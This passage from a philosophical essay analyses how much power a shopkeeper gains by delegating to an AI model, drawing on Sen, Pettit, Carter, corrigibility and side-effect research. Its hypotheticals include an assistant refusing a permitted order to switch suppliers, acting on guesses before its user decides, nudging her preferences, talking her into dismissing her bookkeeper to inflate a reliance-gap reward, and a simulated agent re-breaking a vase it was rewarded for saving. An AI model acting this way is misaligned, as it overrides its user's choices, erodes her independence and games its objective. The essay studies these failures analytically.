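2. She determines whether it occurs if it depends on her choice, so that a different choice would have led to a different result.
3. With an obedient assistant, each of the 64 outcomes depends on Mara's choice in this way.
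4. It makes no difference whether the steps between her choice and the outcome involve her own hands, a machine or another person.

It follows that Mara has power over all 64.

The opening premise is close to the definition in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, an essay in political philosophy. People who think freedom means only the absence of interference can accept the premise too. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) gives the economist Frank Knight as an example. Knight thought it a misuse of words to say that someone too poor to buy a thing lacks the freedom to buy it, and preferred to say that the person lacks the power.

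If power requires that an outcome depend on a person's choice, then getting the preferred outcome by luck is not power. Pettit argues that a person's preference is decisive only if it is satisfied because it is theirs, and only if a different preference would also have been satisfied. Otherwise, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. So if the assistant always produced one particular result, Mara would have no power over the shop, even in a month when she happened to want that result.

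This also explains why outcomes that Mara never chooses should count. Sen thinks a shopper loses freedom when every option except the best one disappears, even if what the shopper takes home is no worse. He points out that standard consumer theory treats this shopper as no worse off, which he thinks confuses the value of the chosen option with the extent of the shopper's freedom.

Whether the assistant obeys is a factual matter, and Pettit would add that control is not enough for freedom if it depends on another's goodwill. The most contestable premise is that the route from choice to outcome doesn't affect whether the outcome is the person's own doing. In its favour, there is no obvious place to draw a line between routes that count and routes that don't. Even the 4 outcomes that Mara can bring about alone depend on electricity, roads and a bank. If a bank transfer is her doing when a clerk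 processes it, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be when software does.

However, an assistant exercises judgement, unlike a road. If Mara orders it to cut costs by a tenth, it might find a cheaper supplier, reduce the stock or cancel the cleaner. Her order settles the size of the cut but leaves the method to the assistant. The argument therefore supports counting as her own power only the features of an outcome that her order settles.

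### Cohen's objection

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people can benefit without exercising freedom. He made the point in a 1993 essay and returned to Amartya Sen's work in *Amartya Sen’s Unequal World* (Cohen, 1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*. According to *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* (Begon, 2015), Cohen's examples include babies, who are nourished without choosing anything, and adults who are fed by a drip. They gain something more than pleasure, but they don't achieve it themselves, so Cohen thought it wrong to call the gain a capability or a freedom.

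Begon quotes a passage in which Cohen separated two things people gain when they use their freedom successfully: events turn out as they want, and they bring this about themselves. He allowed that the second sometimes matters little.

Olsaretti (2005) summarizes the resulting dilemma for Sen. If freedom includes every benefit people would have chosen, the term is too broad. If it includes only what they actively achieve, and a good life consists of such freedom, then Sen has an implausibly "athletic" picture of a good life, in which nothing counts unless one worked for it. Sen replied that he had never intended this picture. Sugden objected on other grounds, arguing in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* that Sen's account of liberty was misleading and that Sen's 1983 defence of it failed.

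Pettit thinks decisive preference avoids the dilemma, since it requires more than luck and less than effort. Begon accepts Cohen's point that freedom requires control, but denies that this damages Sen's approach. She argues that people can gain from things they don't control, and that a government may still have good reason to try to give them control, because doing so respects them as agents. Begon also counts the unconscious patient as having control if the doctors act on the patient's preference because it is the patient's. She and Pettit therefore agree about the patient, and both disagree with Sen about malaria, where nobody consulted the people who benefit.

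Cohen's objection excludes some of what an assistant does for Mara from counting as her own power. If the assistant files a tax form she has never heard of, she avoids a fine, but she has exercised no power over the matter. The objection does not exclude the 48 outcomes she orders, because she gives the orders and the results follow from them.

A benefit that Mara doesn't control can still increase what she does control. Begon argues that people who don't fall ill with malaria can do more, whether or not they chose the policy that protected them. Similarly, Mara can do more when the assistant repairs her till overnight.

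### What a measure should include

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter argued that freedom has value apart from the value of the things it allows a person to do. He concluded that a measure of overall freedom should reflect how much a person can do, without giving extra weight to options that somebody considers good. Sen disagreed. Pettit notes that Sen replied to an earlier criticism from Carter by arguing that the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values them.

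Carter later added an objection about paternalism. Begon reports his claim that a theory which guarantees people the opportunity for certain valuable activities can't avoid favouring some uses of freedom over others. She answers that a theory should guarantee people control over a whole area of life, such as their health, and let them decide how to use that control.

Empowerment follows Carter in leaving the options unranked. As Sen would predict, an assistant can therefore raise the count by adding options that matter to nobody, as with the board of seven switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example. Counting attainable goals is somewhat closer to Sen's view, since someone has to choose which goals to list.

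Carter also thought that one should count the combinations of actions a person can perform together, and this matters for delegation. Suppose three jobs in the shop each take a full day. Mara can do any of them, but only one today, so she has four possibilities, counting doing nothing, or 2 bits. An assistant that can do only the same three jobs would add nothing to a list of single jobs, but Mara could now have any two of them done today. This gives her three more possibilities, seven in all, or about 2.8 bits, so the assistant has added to her power even though it has no skill that she lacks.

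### Ability and ableness

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss distinguished ability, which is what a person can do in general, from ableness, which is what she can do in her present circumstances. A pianist on an island without a piano still has the ability to play, but not the ableness.

An assistant adds mainly to Mara's ableness. With it she is able to choose among 64 outcomes this month, and if her subscription lapses she no longer is, although she hasn't changed. Lessons add to her ability instead. Her skill in giving orders is also an ability, and she keeps it when the assistant is gone, as the pianist keeps hers.

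The difference becomes less clear if assistants are available almost everywhere. People say they can speak to a friend in another country, and nobody objects that they need a telephone to do it. This ability is general in the sense that they have it in nearly every situation, but not in the sense that the pianist's is, because they would lose it if they lost the equipment. If Mara had an assistant on every device she owned, she could order the 48 outcomes from nearly anywhere, but she still couldn't produce them in a week when every assistant was down.

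Total power is therefore a reasonable measure of ableness. It measures, for example, whether Mara can renegotiate her rent before Friday. Someone considering a ten-year loan to her would also want to know what she could do in other circumstances. Fallback power and unaided power measure ableness in circumstances that Mara isn't in, and neither is quite the same as her ability. Her unaided power might be low only because she has no time to use skills she has.

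Equipment alone doesn't determine ableness either. Sen gives the example of two people who own identical bicycles, one of whom is disabled and can't ride. Two shopkeepers with identical assistants can differ in the same way if only one can work out what to ask for. The extra power Mara gets from the assistant depends partly on her, which is one reason to call it hers.

### Independence as directing one's help

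The independent living movement offers the strongest case against valuing only what people can do unaided. It developed among disabled people in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. Ed Roberts, who was largely paralysed by polio, founded the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley, California, with other activists in 1972. Rehabilitation services commonly judged people's independence by how many daily tasks they could perform without help. The movement instead defined independence as control over one's own life, which includes choosing one's helpers and directing what they do, when they do it, and how.

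The definition has since come into use in international law. In 2017 the United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities emphasized the freedom to choose and control, and wrote that independent living should not be understood solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself.

Suppose a woman takes two hours to dress herself but fifteen minutes with an aide's help, and dressing alone leaves her too tired to go to work. The aide does not increase her power if we measure only what she can do unaided. A helper who maximized that measure might refuse to do up her buttons so that she got more practice, and she would have good reason to dismiss that helper. She may prefer to spend her effort on her work, and by the movement's definition she is more independent with the aide than without.

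One of Sen's examples is a disabled woman whose servants take her wherever she wants to go, and Begon remarks that machines could take the servants' place. If the woman's orders can give her power of her own, it would be arbitrary to deny that Mara's orders can do the same for Mara.

But the definition is also demanding. A client whose aides decide when she gets up isn't independent, even if the aides are kind and competent and she would have chosen the same hour. Directing an aide includes training the aide and deciding what the job involves. Begon similarly says that people should control which opportunities are available to them, as well as which they take. Mara can choose among the assistant's 64 outcomes, but the company that sells it may have decided what those outcomes are.

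The two cases also differ because many disabled people can't do the task alone, so they lose no skill by relying on an aide. Mara could do some of her assistant's work herself and may forget how. The movement's argument shows that the help she directs is valuable, but not that her other sources of power are worthless. Even a woman who needs an aide to get out of bed has an obvious interest in having a second aide to call.

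### Whether the assistant could be part of Mara

A more radical defence of total power would deny that the assistant is a helper. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside a person's head can be part of that person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't thinking about.

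They based this on four features of Otto's case. He uses the notebook constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically accepts what he finds there. And the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past, though they were unsure whether this last feature was necessary. They also thought that another person, such as a secretary or accountant, could serve the same function as the notebook, so Mara's bookkeeper might qualify.

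Mara's assistant could have the first three features after a few months of use, but it would mostly lack the fourth, because it produces plans and facts she has never considered. This matters more for power than for memory. Otto wrote the entries in his notebook, so trusting it amounts to trusting himself. If Mara automatically accepts whatever the assistant proposes, she comes closer to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions but has less say in what happens to the shop.

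Their theory is about what a person believes and how she thinks, so even if the assistant were part of Mara's mind, it would not follow that everything it did was her action. Fallback power would also still be meaningful. Mara could ask what she could still do after losing that part of her extended mind, just as doctors can sensibly ask what a patient could still do after losing part of her brain.

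### Four cases

The following cases differ in how the outcome is connected to the person.

| Case | Outcome follows her choice or wish | She makes the choice | She understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious patient, treated as she would have wished | Yes | No, unless she left instructions | Only if she had considered such a case |
| General commanding an army | Yes, for what her orders settle | Yes | She needs to know the effects, not every technique |
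| Disabled person directing an aide | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User whose assistant guesses her wishes before she forms them | Only while the guesses are right | No | Often not |

The example of a general shows most clearly that a person's power can depend on help from others. Alone, she can fight about as well as one soldier, but it would be absurd to measure her power that way. People also hold a general responsible for a massacre she ordered, which would make little sense if the killing were the soldiers' doing alone.

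But her officers also have power of their own. Suppose she can order the army to take any one of eight hills, and her officers then pick one of four routes. There are 32 combinations of hill and route, or 5 bits if every choice is equally likely. Her order carries 3 bits of information about the result, so she has 3 bits of power over the campaign. The officers' choice supplies the other 2. If she also has time to pick the route, she has all 5. Mutual information is the right measure here because it counts only what varies with her order. An assistant that fills in the details of Mara's orders has the same role as the officers.

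The case of the unconscious patient is harder because it depends on how the doctors learned her wishes. If she wrote down her refusal beforehand, she made a choice, and her case is like a command with a long delay. If the doctors had to infer her wishes from what they knew of her, she made no choice and so did not exercise power over the treatment. They still treated her as Sen thought they should, and better than doctors who ignored her wishes would have. Respect for a person's wishes and the person's power are both worth having, but a measure of one will miss cases of the other.

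The aide's client has everything the general has and usually more, since she can see what the aide is doing and correct it as they go. Sen counts such a person as capable of going out whether the people who take her are volunteers or servants under orders. One arrangement may be more secure than the other, but she decides where to go in both.

Suppose the assistant instead guesses which outcome Mara would have ordered and is always right, and that over the years she wants each of the 64 outcomes equally often. Her wishes then carry 6 bits of information about what happens to the shop. If the assistant is right nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other 63 at random, they carry about 4.9 bits. In either case, her actions carry none. On Sen's view she has a great deal of effective freedom, but her empowerment is zero because nothing she does changes the outcome.

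Pettit's account helps explain why this case is more troubling than the patient's. He assumes that what someone would choose depends on what she is like now, so something in her controls the people who act on it. The patient has a settled conviction that the doctors can rely on. But if Mara has never thought about replacing a supplier, she may have no settled disposition for the assistant to detect. She may come to accept the arrangement once the assistant has signed with a new supplier, but her wish would then match the outcome because the outcome had shaped it, as in the prisoner's case.

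The guessing assistant is much less objectionable if Mara can overrule it. Pettit calls this virtual control, in which others act without instructions but the person would step in if the results stopped matching her preferences. If Mara can reliably veto every guess and say what she wants instead, she again has 6 bits of control.

The veto works only if Mara notices a wrong guess in time and knows what to put in its place. Suppose she catches and corrects one wrong guess in four. She is then certain to get the outcome the assistant guessed if she wants it, and has a one-in-four chance of getting any of the other 63 if she wants that one instead. With ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her log2(1 + 63 × 1/16), or about 2.3 bits. An assistant that acts quickly and explains little could therefore leave Mara with very little control, even though she can veto everything it does.

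### Conditions for counting a result as hers

All four cases support requiring that the outcome follow the person's choice or wish because that choice or wish is hers, since otherwise luck would count as power.

The examples of the patient and the guessing assistant support the further requirement that the person make the choice herself, at least when the aim is to measure power. She need not choose afresh each time, since standing orders count, and so does a decision to let a proposal go ahead. But an outcome doesn't count merely because she would have approved it if asked.

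She must also understand what she is choosing. Begon, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, says a choice should be careful, uncoerced and informed by the relevant facts, and made in a clear emotional state without mistaken reasoning. Few business decisions would meet this standard, with or without an assistant, so it seems better to treat understanding as a matter of degree. The general's case suggests that understanding what a choice will do matters more than understanding how it works. The general can command artillery without being able to calculate a shell's path, but not if she has no idea which town it will hit.

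By these conditions, much of Mara's delegated control is her own power, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose that of the 48 outcomes that only the assistant can produce, she understands 16 well enough to know what she would get. The other 32 are technical ways of restructuring her loans that she can't tell apart. She can order any of them by name and the assistant will deliver it, but the choice is hers only in the way that picking a lottery number is. Excluding them leaves her with 32 outcomes in total, or 5 bits instead of 6. The assistant could legitimately add the sixth bit by explaining the loans until she could tell them apart.

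## Control that lasts only while the assistant obeys

If the assistant stopped obeying Mara or its supplier closed her account, her power would fall from 6 bits to 4. Philosophers disagree about whether this possibility already reduces her power while the assistant still does everything she asks.

### The kindly master

On the republican view of freedom, which Pettit defends, people are free only if nobody dominates them, that is, only if they control any power others have to interfere in their choices. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Pettit considers him unfree because he acts only with his master's permission. Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* describes another of Pettit's examples, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband forbids her only macaroons, which she can hide in her skirts, but he could forbid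 much more whenever he pleased.

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit reads Sen's theory as requiring that a person's preference be decisive in two respects. It must be decisive whatever its content, so a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to like prison. It must also be decisive whether or not powerful people favour the person. Otherwise, Pettit argues, a servant who dislikes his master, and whom the master constantly obstructs, could become free by learning to flatter him or by no longer minding having to hide things from him. Pettit finds that as absurd as calling the contented prisoner free.

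Pettit also imagines a ruler who spends a vast oil income, perhaps on a whim, on food, teachers and medical care for poor subjects. They may decline any of it, so their preferences pass the first test, and the ruler will probably remain generous. Pettit still denies that they have the freedom Sen cares about, because nothing binds the ruler to continue. His argument is most persuasive when the subjects must fawn on the ruler's family to keep the benefits. If the ruler asks for nothing, the subjects needn't change their behavior, and the remaining complaint is that they could easily lose the benefits.

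### Sen's reply

Pettit offered this argument as a defence of Sen, but Sen replied to part of it in *The Idea of Justice* (Sen, 2009). He returns to the disabled woman who can go out with the help of either volunteers or servants. Sen agrees that the servants, who must obey her, give her a kind of freedom that the volunteers don't. But he objects that the republican test classes her as unfree both with the volunteers and with no help at all, as if their help made no difference to her freedom.

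Sen concludes that freedom has several aspects and that no single test covers them all. One test is whether the woman can go out, and another is whether she could do so against other people's wishes. Qizilbash adds that one could distinguish the volunteers from the servants within Sen's own approach. If people should be able to achieve self-respect, and depending on goodwill damages it, the woman with volunteers lacks something that the woman with servants has.

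For Mara, this means that how much power she has is separate from how secure it is. She has 6 bits as long as the assistant obeys, and calling those bits insecure doesn't lower the figure.

### Orders that the assistant refuses

Suppose the assistant carries out every order except one: it will not move Mara's records to a rival supplier. Her preference about moving them fails Pettit's first test. The test applies to each choice separately, so she can still choose freely among the other 63 outcomes. Her total power falls by only about 0.02 bits, but that figure understates her loss, because the missing outcome would have let her leave the supplier.

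The share of orders that the assistant obeys can also be misleading, because it obeys every order if Mara never tries to leave. Sen sees some value in such luck. He gives the example of a believer who can live as he wishes because the state happens to enforce his religion, while heretics can't. But Sen agrees that the believer has no real choice about his religion.

Some refusals don't reduce a person's freedom. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) illustrates Pettit's view with a drinker who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. A friend who withholds the key is interfering on the drinker's terms. Likewise, if Mara tells the assistant to refuse any large loan until she has confirmed it the next day, its refusals carry out her order. Pettit would count the same rule as domination if the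 supplier imposed it, even for her own good.

### Power granted by the assistant and by its supplier

Pettit's second test is whether Mara's power depends on anyone's favour, which could be the assistant's or that of whoever controls it. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that individuals and organized groups, including companies and states, can dominate people. Mara could lose control over as many outcomes through a fire at a data centre as through a closed account, but a fire can't dominate anyone because it has no will. A measure of her power should count both losses, but only the closed account would make her unfree in Pettit's sense.

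A test that Simpson takes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny helps show who has power over Mara. We suppose that one party wants to interfere while everyone else's will stays the same, and ask whether that party would succeed. Suppose the assistant refused Mara's orders. If its supplier would notice and restore an earlier version within an hour, she would lose little, so the assistant has little power over her. Now suppose the supplier decided to cut her off while the assistant remained willing to obey. She would lose 48 outcomes at once, so the supplier has great power over her. If nobody could correct or replace the assistant, it would have that power instead, and the supplier might be subject to it too.

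Training the assistant to be obedient doesn't remove Mara's dependence. Kolodny thinks a resolute disposition not to interfere is enough to prevent subordination, but Lovett and Pettit reply that someone who restrains himself still has the power to interfere. Pettit does accept an inner check that makes a person unable to interfere, as a phobia can. So if training made the assistant unable to disobey, it would not be Mara's master. But anyone able to retrain it could still decide which of her orders it obeyed. If she kept a copy on her own computer, the supplier couldn't withdraw it, but the copy might still stop obeying her.

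Mara also has some power over the supplier. For Pettit, a person controls helpers who try to follow her preferences because they fear dismissal. Mara can threaten to drop the supplier if she can easily move to a rival, but the threat becomes less credible as switching gets harder and her bookkeeper retires. Growing reliance can therefore increase the supplier's power over her even if neither the supplier's nor the assistant's intentions have changed.

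If the assistant puts its developer's instructions ahead of Mara's, her orders decide what it does only when the developer doesn't object. A government can also overrule the developer, as the United States did with its export order of June 2026. Pettit doesn't regard all such orders as domination, because citizens who share equal control of their state have some say in how it interferes with them, but a shopkeeper in another country has no share in that control.

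### Whether only probability matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think a simpler idea of freedom can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) holds that people are unfree to do something only if others make it impossible. A threat leaves people free to do the forbidden thing, but those who do it may then be unable to do something else, so the threat can remove their freedom to do both.

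Suppose the supplier would immediately close the account of anyone who criticized it in public. Mara is free to criticize it and free to use the assistant, but she can't do both. Without this rule, she could criticize the supplier or stay silent, and reach any of 64 outcomes for the shop either way, which makes 128 combinations, or 7 bits. With the rule, she has 64 outcomes if she stays silent and 16 if she speaks, which makes 80 combinations, or about 6.3 bits. By Carter's reasoning, she loses the other 48 combinations even if she has no wish to criticize anyone and the supplier never announces the rule, because her options depend on what the supplier would do if she spoke.

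Carter and Kramer can therefore agree with Pettit that a slave who must flatter his master is unfree, since he can't do as he likes without flattering. They disagree with him about a master who would tolerate anything. According to *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020), Carter and Kramer make the slave's unfreedom depend on how likely interference is. They add that people under someone's power are in fact more likely to suffer it. Carter calls the result the "equivalent-judgements thesis", which holds that the two sides define freedom differently but give very similar answers about who is freer than whom.

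However, their answers can differ when other constraints offset a powerful party's bad intentions. Lovett and Pettit also care about probability, but they want protection to be as reliable as possible whatever the powerful party wants, even if it is very unlikely to want to interfere. For example, one supplier may be kind and face no constraints, while another is more tempted to cut Mara off, but contracts and courts would usually stop it. The power figures use Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2 and assume that Mara keeps her fallback power if she loses the assistant.

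| | Kind supplier | Constrained supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it wants to cut her off | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it succeeds if it wants to | 100% | 5% |
| Overall chance that it cuts her off | 1% | 1% |
| Her power, given the overall chance | 5.98 bits | 5.98 bits |
| Her power if it does want to cut her off | 4 bits | 5.89 bits |

If only the overall probability matters, Mara has no reason to prefer either supplier, whereas Pettit's view favours the constrained one. Choosing the constrained supplier also has a practical advantage, because a company's future motives are harder to judge than the terms of a contract, and a new owner or a software update could suddenly change the 1 per cent probability. But if the estimate is sound, Carter and Kramer can reasonably ask what Mara gains from paying for protection against something that will almost never happen.

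Goldwater thinks both sides define interference too narrowly. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner who sits still, and a law interferes with people who never break it. He argues that a slave therefore suffers actual interference even under a kind master. By the same reasoning, a rule that already blocks one of Mara's orders interferes with her before she gives it. It is less clear that a supplier interferes with her merely by being able to add such a rule later.

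If the assistant is available and obedient 99 per cent of the time, the three main views treat the 48 outcomes as follows.

| View | Discount on the 48 outcomes | Mara's power |
|---|---|---|
| Sen's capability | None while the assistant obeys | 6 bits |
| Carter and Kramer | The probability that it won't obey | 5.98 bits |
| Pettit, where only goodwill protects her | Complete | 4 bits |

None of these philosophers measured freedom in bits, so the figures are only translations of their positions. On Carter and Kramer's view, a reliable assistant gives Mara almost as much freedom as one guaranteed to obey. If it obeyed only 90 per cent of the time, she would still have about 5.8 bits.

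### Dependence that no arrangement removes

A complete discount is hard to apply only to the assistant. If the bookkeeper can resign whenever he likes, the same discount reduces Mara's power to 2 bits, and even the outcomes she brings about alone depend on her bank's willingness to serve her.

Simpson argues that Pettit's standard makes freedom impossible for everyone. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two could together. If one master is hostile and the others are kind, the slave plainly depends on the kind ones. Simpson argues that the slave also depends on their goodwill if all three are kind, because two of them could still change their minds. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. The state can protect people from such groups, but Pettit also requires that the people be able to resist the state. A people strong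 enough to do that could also turn on any individual. Simpson concludes that freedom must rest partly on other people's good character, which Pettit's theory rules out.

One possible answer, using Kolodny's test, is that none of the kind masters dominates the slave, because no single one can interfere while the others refuse. Lovett and Pettit argue instead that people don't have the ability to act together until they know that they share the wish to do so and have a way of acting on it. Any two people who live beside a park might be able to overpower a jogger, but two would-be attackers normally don't know about each other, and asking around would be risky.

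Suppose Mara can choose between two equally good assistants from rival suppliers. Neither supplier alone can deprive her of the 48 outcomes, but together they could. On Simpson's argument, she depends on their joint goodwill even if they have never spoken. On Lovett and Pettit's argument, it matters how readily the suppliers could act together, and a shared blacklist of customers would make that easy.

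Lovett and Pettit also ask only for enough protection that a person can look others in the eye without fear or deference, and Pettit accepts that independence from favour comes in degrees. Republican freedom is therefore attainable, and mediated control need not be discounted completely. With enforceable contracts and several independent suppliers, even Pettit could count most of Mara's mediated control as secure.

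### An assistant that shapes what people want

Pettit's tests check whether a person's preferences are decisive, but an assistant might also change those preferences. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that a highly capable AI aligned only with people's intentions will gradually remove their power to control their future. They reason that intentions form partly through social contact, which will come to include contact with AI. People could lose control and still feel they had it, because that feeling is only a rough guide. This loss could happen even if the AI did not seek power and understood what people wanted.

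They illustrate the argument with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value of each action drifts at random. An AI works out which action is best and slightly raises that action's value. In one version, the increase is 1/200 the size of the random changes. Over 10,000 steps, the person comes to choose a single action almost every time and earns much more reward than without the AI. The result is similar when the AI keeps acting on the person's original values.

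The simulation shows that small, consistent nudges can narrow what people choose. It doesn't support the stronger claim that AI systems are guaranteed to reduce human agency, because the researchers built the nudge into the model. Effective empowerment, which depends on the person's habits, falls toward zero, but channel capacity stays at 2 bits because the simulated person can still choose any of the four actions. Whether the person has lost power or only developed a preference therefore depends on which measure one uses.

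Mitelut and colleagues also claim that people lose power as their choices become easier to predict. But Mara can reach the same 64 outcomes whether or not the assistant can guess which one she will order. A correct guess harms her only if someone uses it against her or acts on it before she has decided.

A reader objected that people value having good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve them. The reply was that an AI must treat agency as a separate priority, or it will trade agency away for other things. This is a good answer if the AI follows only people's immediate intentions, but it is less convincing if the AI has learned how much people would want to keep their options open.

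As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems calculate agency separately from reward and penalize the loss of possible goals. They would also have the AI judge safety with as little live human feedback as possible, since a superhuman AI could shape that feedback. Yet they define agency partly as freedom from domination, citing Pettit. People who could no longer correct the AI would depend entirely on its continued good judgement, so by Pettit's test it would dominate them even if it treated them well.

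## Baselines for measuring power without the assistant

To find out how much of her power depends on the assistant, Mara has to compare her actual situation with a baseline, a hypothetical situation in which the assistant doesn't serve her as it does now. Fallback power uses a simple baseline in which the assistant vanishes now and everything else stays the same. Researchers have proposed several other baselines, mostly for different purposes, and they give different results once the assistant has been at work for a while.

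Suppose that three years later the bookkeeper has gone and Mara's skill has faded, so she can bring about only 1 outcome on her own instead of 4. The assistant still delivers all 64. If she had never used an assistant, she would still have the bookkeeper and would have learned four jobs that he can't do, so she could bring about 20 outcomes.

| Baseline | Mara's power in it at the start | Three years later |
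|---|---|---|
| Assistant switched off now | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Assistant never switched on | 4 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Assistant idle for one month, counting that month's results | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Reference assistant that ignores her and acts at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Assistant frozen for one minute | 6 bits | 6 bits |

Only the second baseline shows what the bookkeeper has lost, because the others don't keep both her and her skills. It is also the hardest to estimate, since nobody can observe how the three years would have gone without the assistant.

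### Why rewarding the reliance gap backfires

The assistant can widen the reliance gap, which is the difference between Mara's total power and her fallback power, either by raising her total power or by lowering her fallback power. Rewarding the assistant for the gap would avoid giving it credit for things Mara could do anyway, but it could also reward the assistant for leaving her less able to act without it.

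| | Total power | Fallback power | Reliance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| The assistant upgrades itself to 256 outcomes | 8 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Mara dismisses the bookkeeper | 6 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| She dismisses him and her own skill fades to 1 outcome | 6 bits | 0 bits | 6 bits |

To reach a gap of 6 bits through upgrades alone, the assistant would have to deliver 1,024 outcomes, sixteen times as many as now. Talking Mara into dismissing the bookkeeper and then taking over her remaining jobs would probably be easier, but Mara would gain nothing from it.

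The trap arises because the formula computes fallback power from the present state, which the assistant can change. Designers could instead always subtract the starting value of fallback power, 4 bits. But subtracting a constant never changes which action scores best, so the assistant would behave exactly as if it maximized total power.

One can write all these objectives as

total power + w × fallback power.

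Rewarding the gap means setting w to −1, and rewarding total power alone means setting it to 0. Only a positive w protects the fallback. In the earlier case, the bookkeeper's salary would buy enough computing power to double the assistant's outcomes. Replacing him adds one bit to total power but removes two bits from fallback power, so the assistant keeps him only if w is above 1/2.

### Non-obstruction

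Alexander Turner, who also worked on the theorem about power-seeking, proposed a condition that doesn't reward anything. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

V_g(AI on) ≥ V_g(AI off).

V_g is how well the person would do at goal g if they pursued it the way they actually would. Turning the AI on must leave the person no worse off for any goal in the set. A system that tricks people into bad decisions fails this test, because V_g depends on what they actually do.

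Turner wanted to explain why people value corrigibility. Someone who is unsure what they want has reason to prefer a system that doesn't obstruct any goal they might turn out to have, and letting people correct the system is one way to achieve that. He presented non-obstruction as a way to describe a system's effects, not as a rule for training it.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later analysed the condition alongside "shutdown instructability", a variant of corrigibility. They proved that a system which stays non-obstructive under a suitable range of changes to the person's behaviour and preferences must obey shutdown instructions and keep the person vigilant enough to give them. But a system that obeys the order to shut down may still leave Mara unable to run the shop afterwards.

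At the start, Mara's assistant easily passes the non-obstruction test. She can attain 16 outcomes with it off, and the same 16 plus 48 others with it on. Three years later, she can attain only one outcome without it, but it still passes because it still obeys her. Non-obstruction therefore allows complete deskilling, as long as the assistant does what she could once do herself.

A second check at that point is also easier to pass than the first. The assistant initially had to leave 16 outcomes within her reach, but now it has to leave only one. It could refuse 63 of her 64 orders and still meet the condition. Turner notes that, strictly, non-obstruction should hold at every later point, not only when someone turns the system on. Repeating the check helps against a system that starts to obstruct people later, but each new check compares the system with a person who may have become less capable.

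A single check over a long period could better capture Mara's losses. If the supplier withdrew the assistant in the fourth year, she would have 1 outcome instead of 20, so switching it on would have obstructed 19 goals. But Turner suggests measuring over a limited time, such as a year or a month, to avoid speculating about what else might happen to the world, and most of Mara's losses would fall outside that period.

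The strict condition also rules out some help. If the assistant made Mara take the ten-day course from the earlier example, the delay would lower her capability to attain each of her original 16 outcomes from 1 to about 0.90, so she would do better with the assistant off. One critic pointed out that, under the condition, a tiny gain on one goal ranks above a large gain on almost all of them if the large gain reduces the remaining one even slightly. An AI might then have to withhold information that would help people with most of their goals. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic proposed requiring at least 98 per cent of what the person could attain with the AI off. That threshold would permit a compulsory two-day course but not a ten-day one, and it would still permit complete deskilling.

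The meaning of "off" is also unclear when other AI systems exist. If Mara had not bought this assistant, she might have bought another. Turner describes a series of systems built to make people click on advertisements, each of which makes life slightly worse. A weakly helpful system at the end of the series passes the test, because people could no longer achieve much without it. He recommends comparing such a system with an earlier time, such as the early twenty-first century. In Mara's case, that would be the shop before its first assistant.

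### Starting states, inaction and single steps

Researchers who study side effects have tested this choice of baseline in small simulations. They want an agent to do its task without needless damage, so they subtract from its reward a penalty for how far the world has moved from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of baseline from the measure of distance because each can cause different problems.

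A baseline fixed at the starting state can make an agent prevent changes it didn't cause. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish to a hungry person. Eating is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt when the measure was sensitive to how much had changed. Likewise, if Mara's bookkeeper wanted to retire, an assistant that had to keep the shop as it was would have a reason to stop him.

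The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, a retirement that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the agent. But in another simulation, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise have fallen off a belt and broken. Under most of the penalties tested, it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because an intact vase departed from the baseline. Mara's assistant might similarly persuade the bookkeeper to stay until he had finished the annual accounts and then push him out. A penalty that counts only reductions in Mara's power would avoid this, because keeping the bookkeeper doesn't reduce her power.

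Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent pays for an effect once, when it causes it, and has no reason to undo it later. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the penalty

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|,

where Q_i is how much reward of type i the agent could still obtain after taking action a in state s. The sum runs over a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect in a simulation where an agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner. What an agent can achieve for one goal evidently says something about what it can achieve for others.

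Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is

(1/n) Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0),

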